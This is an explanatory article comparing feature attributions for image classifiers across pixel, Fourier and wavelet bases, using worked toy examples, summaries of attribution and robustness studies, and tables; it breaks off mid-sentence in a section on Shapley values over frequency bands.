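# Feature attribution in frequency and wavelet domains for image classifiers

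## Pixels, Fourier coefficients and wavelet coefficients as units of explanation

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class it can recognise, such as "zebra" or "school bus". Feature attribution methods explain one such score by giving each part of the input a number for how much it mattered to that score. When the parts are pixels, researchers usually display the numbers as a pixel heatmap, which is laid over the picture and often uses red for pixels that raised the score and blue for pixels that lowered it.

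A computer can store an image as pixels, as a sum of waves that each run across the whole frame, or as a sum of small ripples that each sit in one place. It records one number per wave (a Fourier coefficient) or per ripple (a wavelet coefficient). All three forms describe the same image, and an attribution method can score the parts of any of them. *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology* (Singh, Ha and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to networks that estimate cosmological parameters from simulated data, because cosmologists wanted to know which frequencies a network used.

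The choice of unit deserves some suspicion. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method rests on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and which reference input to compare against. They list five such assumptions but don't list the unit separately, though it can also change the result completely.

### Gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients

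A stripe detector takes an image of four pixels in a row, computes the score x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, and outputs "striped" whenever the score is positive. For an image with brightness (5, 3, 5, 3), the score is 4.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes very slightly. Here it is (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying each gradient value by the pixel's brightness gives a second attribution, input times gradient. Its values, (5, −3, 5, −3), add up to the score.

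The gradient and input times gradient measure different things. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a forecast of capital after ten years that equals 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the forecast if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor has put 1,000 dollars into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 dollars and the second only 100. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls the gradient a measure of sensitivity, and input times gradient and related methods measures of saliency.

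Both attributions fail when a network saturates, meaning that its output no longer responds to small changes in the input. Suppose the stripe detector caps its score at 1. At (5, 3, 5, 3) the uncapped sum is 4, so a small change to any pixel leaves the score at 1, and both attributions are zero everywhere. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that avoids this problem. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as the black image (0, 0, 0, 0), to the real image, then multiplies the average by the difference between image and baseline. In the capped example the gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1) for the first quarter of the path and zero afterwards, which gives attributions of (1.25, −0.75, 1.25, −0.75). These sum to 1, the capped score. In general, the attributions add up to the score at the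 input minus the score at the baseline, a property called completeness.

The attribution still depends on the choice of baseline. Replacing the black baseline with mid-grey, (4, 4, 4, 4), changes the uncapped detector's attribution from (5, −3, 5, −3) to (1, 1, 1, 1). Input times gradient has a similar weakness. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reports that a constant shift of the input changes this attribution even where the plain gradient stays the same. Adding 10 to every pixel of the toy image leaves the score at 4 but changes the attribution to (15, −13, 15, −13).

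### A pattern that no single pixel carries

With the grey baseline, the heatmap of the stripe detector is a single flat colour, and so is the common "saliency map", which takes the absolute value of the gradient. Both maps correctly show that all four pixels mattered equally, but a reader learns from them only that the detector used the whole image, not that it responds to alternation, which is a relation between neighbouring pixels. The signed gradient does contain the alternation, but while this is visible in four numbers, it is hard to see in the 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 photograph.

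Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a one-dimensional test case in which they knew the right answer beforehand. The inputs were pure oscillations from two classes, one centred on 1 Hz and the other on 4 Hz. They wrote the classifier by hand as a small network with two filters, one that passes only slow oscillations and one that passes only fast ones. Integrated gradients over time points produced periodic bumps that did not show what the network was doing. Integrated gradients over frequencies assigned all the attribution to the 1 Hz component for the first class and to the 4 Hz component for the second. The demonstration is clean, but the setup strongly favours frequency attribution because they designed the classifier to sort by frequency.

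*Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data* (de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues, 2020) compared pixel and frequency attributions for a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained on photographs of textures. For randomly drawn "banded" and "woven" images, the team found it difficult to judge from the pixel heatmaps whether colour, shape or texture drove the prediction. The frequency attributions peaked sharply at high frequencies that matched the regular spacing in each image. The comparison rests on the team's own reading of a few examples, and they chose classes that are practically defined by repetition.

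### The Fourier transform: frequency without place

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of light and dark stripes that fills the frame, with one direction and one spacing. Its coefficient is a complex number whose magnitude gives the wave's strength and whose angle gives its phase, or where the crests fall. Frequency along each axis runs from 0, meaning no change along that axis, to 1/2, meaning one oscillation every two pixels, the finest a pixel grid can represent.

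For the four-pixel image, the constant wave is (½, ½, ½, ½) and the fastest wave is (½, −½, ½, −½). Two more waves have one cycle across the four pixels. Multiplying the image by a wave pixel by pixel and adding the products gives that wave's coefficient. The image (5, 3, 5, 3) has a coefficient of 8 on the constant wave, 2 on the fastest wave and 0 on the other two. It is therefore a uniform brightness of 4 plus a pattern that alternately adds and subtracts 1.

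A single Fourier coefficient, however, does not show where in the image a pattern occurs. If only the left half of the image has stripes, (5, 3, 4, 4), all four coefficients are non-zero, because waves that span the whole image must cancel one another on the right. The strength of the alternating wave falls from 2 to 1, but that number does not show where the stripes are. Their position is encoded only in how the phases of several waves combine, which a person cannot read from a list of coefficients.

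### The wavelet transform: place, scale and orientation

Wavelets keep some information about both position and frequency. A wavelet is a short oscillation that fades to zero on either side. The wavelet transform measures how closely parts of the image match shifted and stretched copies of one basic pattern, the mother wavelet. Each coefficient therefore has a position and a scale, which is the size of the detail it describes.

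The Haar wavelet, the oldest and simplest, compares neighbours. For four pixels there are two fine coefficients, (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₃ − x₄)/√2, one coarse coefficient that compares the left half with the right, (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2, and one proportional to the overall average, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2. The image (5, 3, 5, 3) has fine coefficients √2 and √2, coarse coefficient 0 and average coefficient 8. The half-striped image (5, 3, 4, 4) has fine coefficients √2 and 0, which locate the stripes in the left half.

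*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) describes repeating the same procedure on larger signals. One filter extracts the fine detail, and another extracts a smoothed version at half the resolution. Both filters then run again on the smoothed version to produce the next coarser scale. Photographs have two dimensions, so each round yields three panels of detail. For a two-by-two block of pixels, the Haar version takes left minus right, top minus bottom, and one diagonal minus the other, which capture vertical, horizontal and diagonal structure respectively.

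Each scale covers roughly a doubling of frequency. The finest scale covers about 1/4 to 1/2 oscillation per pixel, and the next about 1/8 to 1/4. Wavelets give up some precision in frequency to gain information about location, so a wavelet attribution cannot distinguish two regular patterns within the same doubling as sharply as a Fourier attribution can. The mother wavelet also affects what a coefficient means. Haar coefficients pick up abrupt jumps, while the smoother Daubechies wavelets suit gradual transitions. Hege, Kolek and Kutyniok (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Wavelets*, point to the practical advantage that a few non-zero wavelet coefficients can represent a natural image, which is also why compression software uses wavelets.

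### The gradient is the same in every basis, the shares are not

The Fourier transform with the scaling above and the Haar transform are both orthonormal: their waves or wavelets all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. For such transforms a short calculation connects pixel gradients to coefficient gradients. Write the transform as a matrix U with one wave or wavelet per row, so that the coefficients are c = Ux. Because U is orthonormal, its transpose undoes it, x = Uᵀc. (For complex waves the transpose also flips the sign of the imaginary parts, and the usual word is "unitary".) Now treat the classifier as a function of the coefficients: turn them back into pixels, then run the network. The chain rule gives

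∂f/∂cₖ = Σₙ (∂f/∂xₙ)(∂xₙ/∂cₖ) = Σₙ Uₖₙ (∂f/∂xₙ).

The right-hand side is the transform applied to the pixel gradient. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) calls this the basis trick and proves that the gradient transforms this way if and only if the transform is unitary.

The Fourier and wavelet gradients can therefore be computed from the pixel gradient, and either can be converted back without loss. A frequency map of sensitivity contains no information about the network that the signed pixel gradient lacks, but it presents that information differently. In the stripe example, the pixel gradient (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes a single nonzero coefficient, 2, on the alternating wave.

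The condition matters in practice because many software libraries leave the factor ½ out of the forward Fourier transform and correct for it in the inverse. The alternating coefficient is then 4 and its true gradient is 1, but transforming the pixel gradient with the same routine gives 4. The popular biorthogonal wavelets are not orthonormal either. It is safer to place the inverse transform in front of the network and let the software differentiate through it. *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* (2021) does this for wavelets, and *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) attaches an inverse Fourier layer to networks for time series.

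Input times gradient behaves differently, because it multiplies two lists entry by entry and a change of basis does not respect that operation. The total survives and the shares do not:

| Unit | Value in (5, 3, 5, 3) | Gradient | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Pixel 2 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Pixel 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Pixel 4 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Constant wave | 8 | 0 | 0 |
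| Alternating wave | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Other two waves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine Haar, left | √2 | √2 | 2 |
| Fine Haar, right | √2 | √2 | 2 |
| Coarse Haar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Haar average | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The shares in each basis add up to the full score of 4. The pixel version splits the score into large positive and negative shares that mostly reflect overall brightness. The Fourier version assigns all of it to the alternation, and the Haar version splits it evenly between left and right. Transforming the pixel heatmap does not produce the Fourier shares. The Fourier transform of (5, −3, 5, −3) puts 2 on the constant wave and 8 on the alternating one, and neither number is a share of the score.

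Integrated gradients work the same way. A straight line between baseline and image stays straight after a linear transform, so the basis trick also applies to the averaged gradient, and the total attribution stays the same while its division among the coefficients changes. Switching from a black to a grey baseline, which greatly changed the pixel attribution, leaves the Fourier and Haar attributions of the stripe detector unchanged, because the two baselines differ only in overall brightness and the detector ignores brightness. Kechris and colleagues extended the definition to complex coefficients and showed that completeness still holds. Kasmi and colleagues state that completeness in the wavelet domain requires a smooth mother wavelet and that Haar does not qualify. That seems too strict, because on a finite pixel grid the inverse transform is a matrix multiplication, which is differentiable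 for every wavelet, and the Haar shares above do add up to 4, as completeness requires.

Waves are still not inherently a truer unit of explanation than pixels. Take a classifier whose score is the brightness of the first pixel. The pixel attribution, (5, 0, 0, 0), describes it perfectly. The Fourier attribution of the same score assigns 4 to the constant wave and 1 to the alternating wave, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier is partly detecting fine stripes. A basis explains a classifier well when the classifier's computation is simple in that basis, but nobody knows beforehand which basis that is for a trained network.

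### Four questions behind the word "important"

Researchers who score frequencies or wavelets mean different things by a high score. They use these scores to answer at least four questions, and the answers can differ for the same image.

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how the output would change if the input changed. On a blank grey image, (4, 4, 4, 4), the stripe detector still has a gradient of 2 on the alternating wave, although the image contains no stripes and the wave contributes nothing to the output. A sensitivity map can therefore highlight frequencies that are barely present in the image.

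Another question is how the classifier's score changes when a feature is removed. Deleting the alternating wave from (5, 3, 5, 3) leaves flat grey and a score of 0. Replacing the first pixel with black gives a score of −1, while replacing it with mid-grey gives 3, so whether the classifier still labels the image "striped" depends on the replacement. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) formalizes this idea by defining a set of features as necessary if replacing it with random reference values brings the model's average output close to its output with no information about the input.

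A single coefficient can be enough to keep the decision. One fine Haar coefficient, with everything else at zero, reconstructs to (1, −1, 0, 0) and scores 2, which still counts as striped. Either of the two fine coefficients is sufficient, so neither is necessary. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) had already drawn this distinction for images. It defined the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification and the smallest region whose removal prevents one, and the two regions visibly differ in its example photograph of seals. Sufficient sets are also often not unique. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) searches for minimal groups of image regions that keep at least 90 percent of the original class score while the rest of the picture is blurred, and it collects several such groups for a single image.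 A method that returns only one group doesn't show the reader that others would also have been enough.

The last question is how to divide the score among the features. Input times gradient and integrated gradients are two ways to do this, and Shapley values, from game theory, are a third. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the score when features are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. The computation required grows very quickly with the number of features, so de Mijolla and colleagues group Fourier coefficients into frequency bins first. Integrated gradients and Shapley values produce shares that sum to a fixed total, but input times gradient does so only for simple models like the stripe detector. The three methods can give different shares when features interact.

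One set of scores cannot serve all these purposes. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) supports part of this claim with the example of a linear model on D features, which has D weights and one constant term. A map with D numbers therefore cannot describe both the model's local sensitivity and its total output. Changing from pixels to waves does not help, because D stays the same.

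### Frequency as a means to a better pixel heatmap

Some methods with "frequency" in the title do not explain classifications in terms of frequencies. Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, split the spectrum of an image into a low and a high band, perturb each band with separate random noise, and accumulate the network's gradients on the perturbed images as they push the image towards a different classification. A setting α controls how much weight each band gets. The gradients are taken with respect to pixels, and the result is an ordinary heatmap.

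Yavari and colleagues' main measure is the insertion score, which tracks how fast the class probability rises as pixels are returned to an empty image in order of attribution. Their heatmap scored significantly better than that of its predecessor, AttEXplore, on four of five networks, by up to 15.4 percent. The best α differed between networks. It is the setting whose perturbations yield the most useful ranking of pixels, so it cannot be read as even a crude two-band attribution, and a network that does best with the high band does not necessarily rely on high frequencies. Yavari and colleagues do not measure how much of the class score either band accounts for. FORGrad, an earlier technique they discuss, also uses pixels as its units of explanation. It filters high frequencies out of the gradient because max-pooling and striding, two operations that shrink the image inside a network, leave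 noise there, and the result is a cleaner heatmap.

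## Fourier sensitivity maps: which frequencies disturb a classifier

The most direct way to test a classifier's sensitivity to a frequency is to add a wave of that frequency to an image and check whether the classifier still gives the right answer. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) does this for one wave after another and plots the error rates on a grid called a Fourier heat map. The map describes how a network behaves over a whole test set and does not explain any single prediction.

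### Adding one wave at a time

Each cell (i, j) of the grid stands for one wave, with slow waves near the centre and fast ones towards the edges. For each cell, Yin and colleagues construct a striped pattern Uᵢⱼ whose Fourier transform is zero everywhere except at (i, j) and at the mirror-image position, which any real-valued wave also occupies. The pattern has length 1, meaning that the squares of its values add up to 1. They multiply it by a fixed size v and a random sign r, add it to each colour channel of every test image X, and record the share of images that the network gets wrong:

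H(i, j) = (1/n) Σₗ 1[f(Xₗ + r·v·Uᵢⱼ) ≠ yₗ]

Here yₗ is the correct label of image l, and 1[…] equals 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise.

The experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, used v = 4 and 1,000 test images. Those on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, used v = 15.7 and the full validation set. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. If v applies to each colour channel separately, as the formula suggests, the typical change per pixel is 4/32, or about 0.13, on CIFAR-10 and 15.7/224, or about 0.07, on ImageNet. A person can still recognise the object through such stripes, but some of them reduced accuracy on ImageNet to below 30 percent.

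On CIFAR-10, a network with standard training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Two other training methods greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest: Gaussian noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images, and adversarial training, which uses images altered just enough to fool the network. Noise augmentation had the same effect on ImageNet, but that comparison did not include adversarial training.

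Part of the rise at the lowest frequencies comes from the networks' different error rates on clean images, because the map plots total error rather than the increase in error. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the standard network misclassifies 3.7 percent, the noise-augmented one 6.3 percent and the adversarially trained one 12.8 percent. Subtracting each network's clean error would make the maps easier to compare. But some of the low-frequency weakness is real. Artificial fog changes an image mostly at low frequencies, and average accuracy on foggy images was 90 percent for the standard network but 72 and 73 percent for the other two, a bigger gap than on clean images.

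Fog also revealed a limit of the method. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added random noise that had the same average strength at each frequency as the fog. The network's heat map improved at low frequencies, but its accuracy on the thickest fog was 46 percent, compared with 74 percent for the standard network. Robustness to single waves, which the heat map measures, evidently does not guarantee robustness to fog, which changes many waves together in a way that depends on the image.

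### One gradient per image

A heat map takes a lot of computation because the network must classify every test image once per wave. On CIFAR-10, where symmetry makes half of the 1,024 cells redundant, 1,000 images require about half a million classifications. Krishnamachari and colleagues obtain a similar profile from one gradient per image by converting the pixel gradient to the Fourier basis.

They start from the gradient of the loss, which measures how badly the network does on the correct label, and average it over the three colour channels. The Fourier transform of the result is a grid of complex numbers F(u, v). They square the magnitudes, add them up over each ring at distance k from the centre of the grid, and divide by the total, leaving out the constant wave:

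Pₖ = Σ₍ring k₎ |F(u, v)|² / Σ₍all rings₎ |F(u, v)|²

The list P₁, P₂, … is the Fourier sensitivity for one image. Averaging the lists over 1,000 validation images gives a profile of the network.

The profiles depended strongly on the data. Networks with standard training were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, to low frequencies on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and to a wide range of frequencies on ImageNet, with a peak in the middle. Adversarial training moved the peak to low frequencies on all three datasets. Training on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of artworks, which removes texture as a clue to the class, had a similar but weaker effect.

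Krishnamachari and colleagues also compared the gradient profiles with the errors caused by adding waves like those Yin and colleagues used. The standard CIFAR-10 network made the most errors under medium and high frequencies, and the standard SVHN network under low and medium ones, consistent with their gradients. This is good evidence that the gradient method, which takes less computation, and the added-wave method measure related things, at least for broad frequency bands.

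The exact shape of a profile is less reliable. Pₖ is a sum over the ring, not an average, and a ring at distance 100 contains about ten times as many coefficients as a ring at distance 10. A gradient with equal power at every coefficient would therefore give a profile that rises steadily until the rings reach the edge of the grid. For the same reason, the ImageNet profile could peak in the middle even if the power per coefficient were highest at the lowest frequencies. If a network responds to red stripes against green ones, its gradients in those two channels have opposite signs and cancel when the colour channels are averaged. Dividing by the total also removes the overall strength of the gradient, so a robust network and a fragile one can have identical profiles.

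### Gradients of cosine coefficients

A third kind of map replaces the Fourier transform with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. It writes an image as a sum of products of a horizontal and a vertical cosine, and each coefficient is an ordinary real number with no phase. *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* (2022) introduced the spectrum saliency map, the gradient of the loss J with respect to these coefficients:

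S = ∂J(IDCT(DCT(x)), y) / ∂DCT(x)

IDCT is the inverse transform, which turns the coefficients back into pixels before they enter the network. Low frequencies sit in the upper left corner of the map. The real coefficients are convenient, but a product of two cosines is the sum of two diagonal waves that lean in opposite directions. Unlike a Fourier map, a spectrum saliency map therefore cannot separate a network's responses to the two diagonals.

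The paper that introduced the map argues that different networks use similar regions of an image, because the objects are in fixed places, but rely on different frequencies. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, give an example from the detection of AI-generated images. They averaged spectrum saliency maps over one dataset for each of four detectors, and the maps differ visibly. They conclude that the detectors exploit different frequency features, but gradient maps show only that the detectors are sensitive to different frequencies.

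### Sensitivity without reliance

The gap between those two statements is easiest to see in a classifier that reacts to something its images never contain. Suppose every image in a collection of four-pixel pictures has the form (a, a, b, b), and the task is to decide whether the left half is brighter. A classifier computes

score = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄) + 3(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)

and answers "left" when the score is positive. On every image in the collection the second bracket is zero, so the classifier is always right. For (5, 5, 3, 3) the score is 4.

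The gradient is (4, −2, 2, −4). Its coefficient on the alternating wave (½, −½, ½, −½) is 6, and the rest of the gradient has length 2. Subtracting one unit of the alternating wave from the image lowers the score from 4 to −2 and changes the classifier's answer, so both a gradient profile and a heat map would highlight this wave. But removing it from every image in the collection would change nothing, because none of the images contains it.

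Training can leave such a sensitivity in place. Each gradient-descent update to a linear classifier's weights is a combination of training images, so if no training image contains the alternating wave, the weight on that wave keeps its random starting value. Deep networks are more complicated, but a similar effect is plausible because natural photographs have very little energy at high frequencies. A heat map is computed using waves of the same size at every frequency. That size is small compared with what a photograph already contains at low frequencies, but it can be far larger than what the photograph contains at high frequencies.

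Krishnamachari and colleagues trained networks with an extra penalty that shifts the gradient to chosen frequencies. One version, trained on 25 ImageNet classes, penalised the share of gradient power at distances below N/3, where N is the image width (about 75 for N = 224). High frequencies came to dominate its gradient profile, but the network could still classify most images from low frequencies alone. Removing everything beyond distance 37 lowered its accuracy from 87.3 to 78.2 percent, similar to the standard network's fall from 84.6 to 77.2 percent. The penalty did not force the low-frequency gradient to exactly zero, but a reader who treated sensitivity as reliance would still have badly misjudged which frequencies the network could use.

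The size of the coefficients is a likely explanation. A slow wave with a small gradient and a big enough coefficient can contribute far more to the score than a fast wave with a large gradient.

Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, tracked the gradient spectrum of a ResNet-50 during training on CIFAR-10. Its peak began at low frequencies, moved to high ones within about 20 epochs (passes through the training data), and stayed there. They then tested networks on images stripped of their low frequencies. Accuracy was 43.2 percent with only the frequencies beyond distance 10 left, and 10.5 percent with only those beyond distance 16, which is about what guessing achieves with ten classes. So the network was most sensitive to a range whose upper end, on its own, gave roughly chance accuracy. However, images with only their finest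 detail look unlike anything in the training set, and a network may fail on them for that reason alone. Yin and colleagues found that networks trained from the start on strongly high-pass-filtered ImageNet images exceeded 50 percent accuracy, so the high frequencies do contain usable information, but this does not show that an ordinarily trained network uses it.

### High-frequency power from the architecture

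Gradient maps have a further problem, which has more to do with how networks are built than with what they learn. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) compared the frequency content of pixel heatmaps from different methods on ImageNet. Heatmaps computed from gradients contained much more high-frequency power than those from methods that only alter the image and observe the output. The gradient itself already contained this excess.

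They traced the gradient's high-frequency power mainly to max-pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small block. During backpropagation, the position of that value receives the block's entire gradient and the others receive nothing, which produces a checkerboard pattern. Average-pooling spreads the gradient evenly over the block. In a ResNet-50, high-frequency power jumped at each pooling stage, whether the network was trained or had random weights. Replacing the shrinking operations with average-pooling reduced the jumps, but it removed strided convolutions (filters that skip positions) along with max-pooling, so it does not separate the two causes. A test on VGG16, an older convolutional network, helps a little in separating them. Max-pooling that moved one position at a time, and so skipped none, added less high-frequency power than the usual version,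 which moves two.

Their remedy is FORGrad, the gradient filter mentioned earlier. They choose its cut-off frequency separately for each network and method by trying many values on 1,280 images and keeping the one with the highest faithfulness, defined as the insertion score minus the deletion score. Deletion tracks how fast the class probability falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed. For input times gradient on a ResNet-50, the best cut-off was 10 on a scale where 224 leaves the gradient untouched, so the filter removed almost all frequencies. The table gives their results on separate test images. μFidelity measures how well the attributions of random groups of pixels predict the fall in score when those pixels are removed. Instability measures how much the explanation changes when noise is added to the image; lower is better.

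| Method (ResNet-50) | Faithfulness, before → after | μFidelity, before → after | Instability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.67 → 0.53 |
| Input times gradient | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.42 → 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.72 → 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (mean gradient over noisy copies) | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
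| VarGrad (variance over noisy copies) | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.46 → 0.44 | 0.003 → 0.004 |

Faithfulness improves substantially for the simpler methods but not for VarGrad, so the claim of consistent improvement is slightly overstated. Faithfulness was also the score used to select the filter, so it is the measure most likely to favor filtering. μFidelity hardly changed. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the measure, and they have some evidence, since a meaningless map of scattered pixels scored 0.31 on it and a meaningless smooth blob only 0.14. RISE, the best method that does not use gradients, reached a faithfulness of 0.41, still higher than filtered SmoothGrad, but it took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 48 for filtered SmoothGrad.

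### Is the high-frequency gradient noise?

Muzellec and colleagues filter out the high-frequency part of the gradient, which they consider uninformative. They used the gradient to predict how the output changes when the image changes, and found that the filtered gradient predicted almost as well as the full one. But the result of such a test depends on how the image is changed. Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal, so a smooth change cannot show whether the high-frequency part of the gradient matters. When Yin and colleagues made high-frequency changes, standard networks misclassified many of the images.

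A small example suggests how both findings can hold. Suppose a network computes max(x₁, x₂) + max(x₃, x₄) and its input is the almost flat image (4.1, 3.9, 4.1, 3.9). The gradient is (1, 0, 1, 0), with a coefficient of 1 on the constant wave and 1 on the alternating wave. With average-pooling, it would be (½, ½, ½, ½), with nothing on the alternating wave. The high-frequency part in the max-pooling case is a correct derivative. If c is the image's coefficient on the alternating wave, here 0.2, the score equals 8 + |c|, so lowering c by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1, as the gradient predicts. The gradient also predicts that lowering c by 1 would reduce the score from 8.2 to 7.2, but the score rises to 8.8 because the other pixel in each pair is now the larger one. The network responds to fine alternation, but its gradient describes that response only for changes smaller than the gap between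 neighbouring pixels.

Filtering out high frequencies does more harm to a spectral map than to a pixel heatmap. The heatmap can still show where the important regions are, but the spectral map loses frequencies it is supposed to measure. A better safeguard is to compute the map for the same architecture with random weights to see how much of the high-frequency power was there before training. Comparisons that keep the architecture fixed, such as standard against adversarial training of one network, are also fairly safe because the pooling layers are the same. A difference between two architectures could come from their pooling layers alone. Heat maps made with added waves are less affected by the artefact because the waves have a realistic size, and attributions that multiply the gradient by the coefficient shrink it wherever the image has little high-frequency energy.

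### Vision transformers and image-text models

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and exchange information between them, with no max-pooling. The vision transformer that Krishnamachari and colleagues examined was still sensitive to middle and high frequencies, which suggests that pooling is not the only source of high-frequency gradients. Muzellec and colleagues found that their filter helped a vision transformer less than convolutional networks, which they attribute to the absence of pooling and striding and to smoother gradients. The first result concerns the shape of a sensitivity profile and the second the benefit of a filter, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they leave open what causes high-frequency sensitivity in transformers. Cutting the image into patches is also a strided operation, with a stride equal to the patch width, so it would be worth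 checking whether the patch grid adds a pattern of its own to the gradient.

In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) used a different measurement on three newer transformers: two versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. They divided each image's spectrum into 12 bands and tested how well a linear formula could predict the energy in each band from the network's internal values at several depths. Prediction was best in the middle layers of all three networks and worse at the output. CLIP's last step, a projection into the space it shares with text, lost no more information about the spectrum than a random projection of the same size. In DINOv2, the step that gathers the image into a single output vector lost information across the whole spectrum.

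These numbers show which frequency information a layer holds, but later layers may not use it. They also may not show that the layer encodes frequency itself. Pictures of grass have a lot of fine detail, so a layer that only detects grass would still help predict high-frequency energy. A Fourier heat map of CLIP would instead show whether adding stripes of a given spacing changes the caption that the network matches to the image.

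## Scoring frequency bands by removing them

The basic procedure takes the Fourier transform of an image, sets every coefficient in one band to zero, inverts the transform and runs the classifier on the result. The band's score is the change in the classifier's output. If the image has no content in that band, removing it changes nothing and the score is zero. A sensitivity map, by contrast, can highlight frequencies that did not affect the decision, because a classifier can be highly sensitive to frequencies that its images never contain.

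### Removing one band from a pair of faces

Huber and Damer (2024), in *Beyond Spatial Explanations*, applied this procedure to face recognition. A face recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system accepts two photographs as the same person when their lists are similar enough. The measure is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. For each band B, Huber and Damer remove the band from both photographs and compute

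h(B) = |s − s(B)|

where s is the similarity of the intact pair and s(B) that of the filtered pair. They keep the constant wave, so the average brightness stays the same, and rescale the scores of each pair to add up to 1. A second version keeps the sign of the change.

The photographs measured 112 by 112 pixels, so frequencies along each axis ran up to 56 cycles per image. The bands were rings around the centre of the spectrum, and Huber and Damer tried widths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 14. (The printed mask formula would delete every frequency, but the text makes clear that only those between a band's two limits should be removed.) They tested two networks with the same 100-layer architecture, ElasticFace-Arc and CurricularFace, on 3,000 matching and 3,000 non-matching pairs from the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset.

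In the matching pairs they show, frequencies from 1 to 28 had the most influence and those from 40 to 56 had less. Removing a band lowered the similarity of matching pairs and mostly raised that of non-matching pairs. When they shrank the photographs to a quarter of their width and enlarged them again, which destroys fine detail, the influence shifted further towards low frequencies. This is a useful check because the correct result was known beforehand.

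They also deleted bands in order of their scores and tracked the verification error over the whole collection. The error rose faster than when they deleted bands in random order, for both networks and all five widths. But random order is a weak baseline if low frequencies matter for nearly every face. A better comparison would be to delete bands from the lowest frequency upwards for every pair, which would show whether scores computed for each pair improve on a fixed order.

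A face with one ring of frequencies missing is still recognisable, so the filtered images are only mildly unusual. However, a sharp cut in the spectrum leaves faint ripples beside edges, and h(B) includes their effect on the network. Both photographs in a pair receive similar ripples, which could explain part of the rise in similarity between different people. The rescaling makes such small effects look bigger, because the scores of a non-matching pair add up to 1 even if no removal changed the similarity by much.

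### When two bands carry the same evidence

Removing bands one at a time can miss important evidence. Suppose a classifier can recognise zebras from either broad stripes in a low-frequency band or fine hair in a high-frequency band. The zebra probability is 0.9 with either band or both, and 0.1 with neither. Removing one band changes nothing because the other is sufficient, so both bands score zero, even though removing them together lowers the probability by 0.8.

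Shapley values deal with this by averaging each band's contribution over every order in which the bands could be added to an empty image. If the low band is added first, it raises the probability by 0.8 and the high band then adds 0. If the high band is added first, the contributions are reversed. Each band therefore gets a value of 0.4, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.8. The table compares this classifier with two others.

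| Classifier | No bands | Low only | High only | Both | Loss when removed (low, high) | Shapley value (low, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either band is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Both bands are needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Partly overlapping evidence | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3 |

In the last row, the low band adds 0.6 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.5. The scores from removing one band at a time add up to 0.6 in that row, which leaves 0.2 of the rise unexplained. In the second row they add up to 1.6, twice the rise.

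In the first two rows, a classifier that needs both bands has the same Shapley values as one that can use either one alone, even though filtering out the high band would ruin the first classifier and leave the second unharmed. Determining what a filter would do to a classifier therefore requires the probabilities from which the Shapley values are computed.

With n bands, the value of band i is

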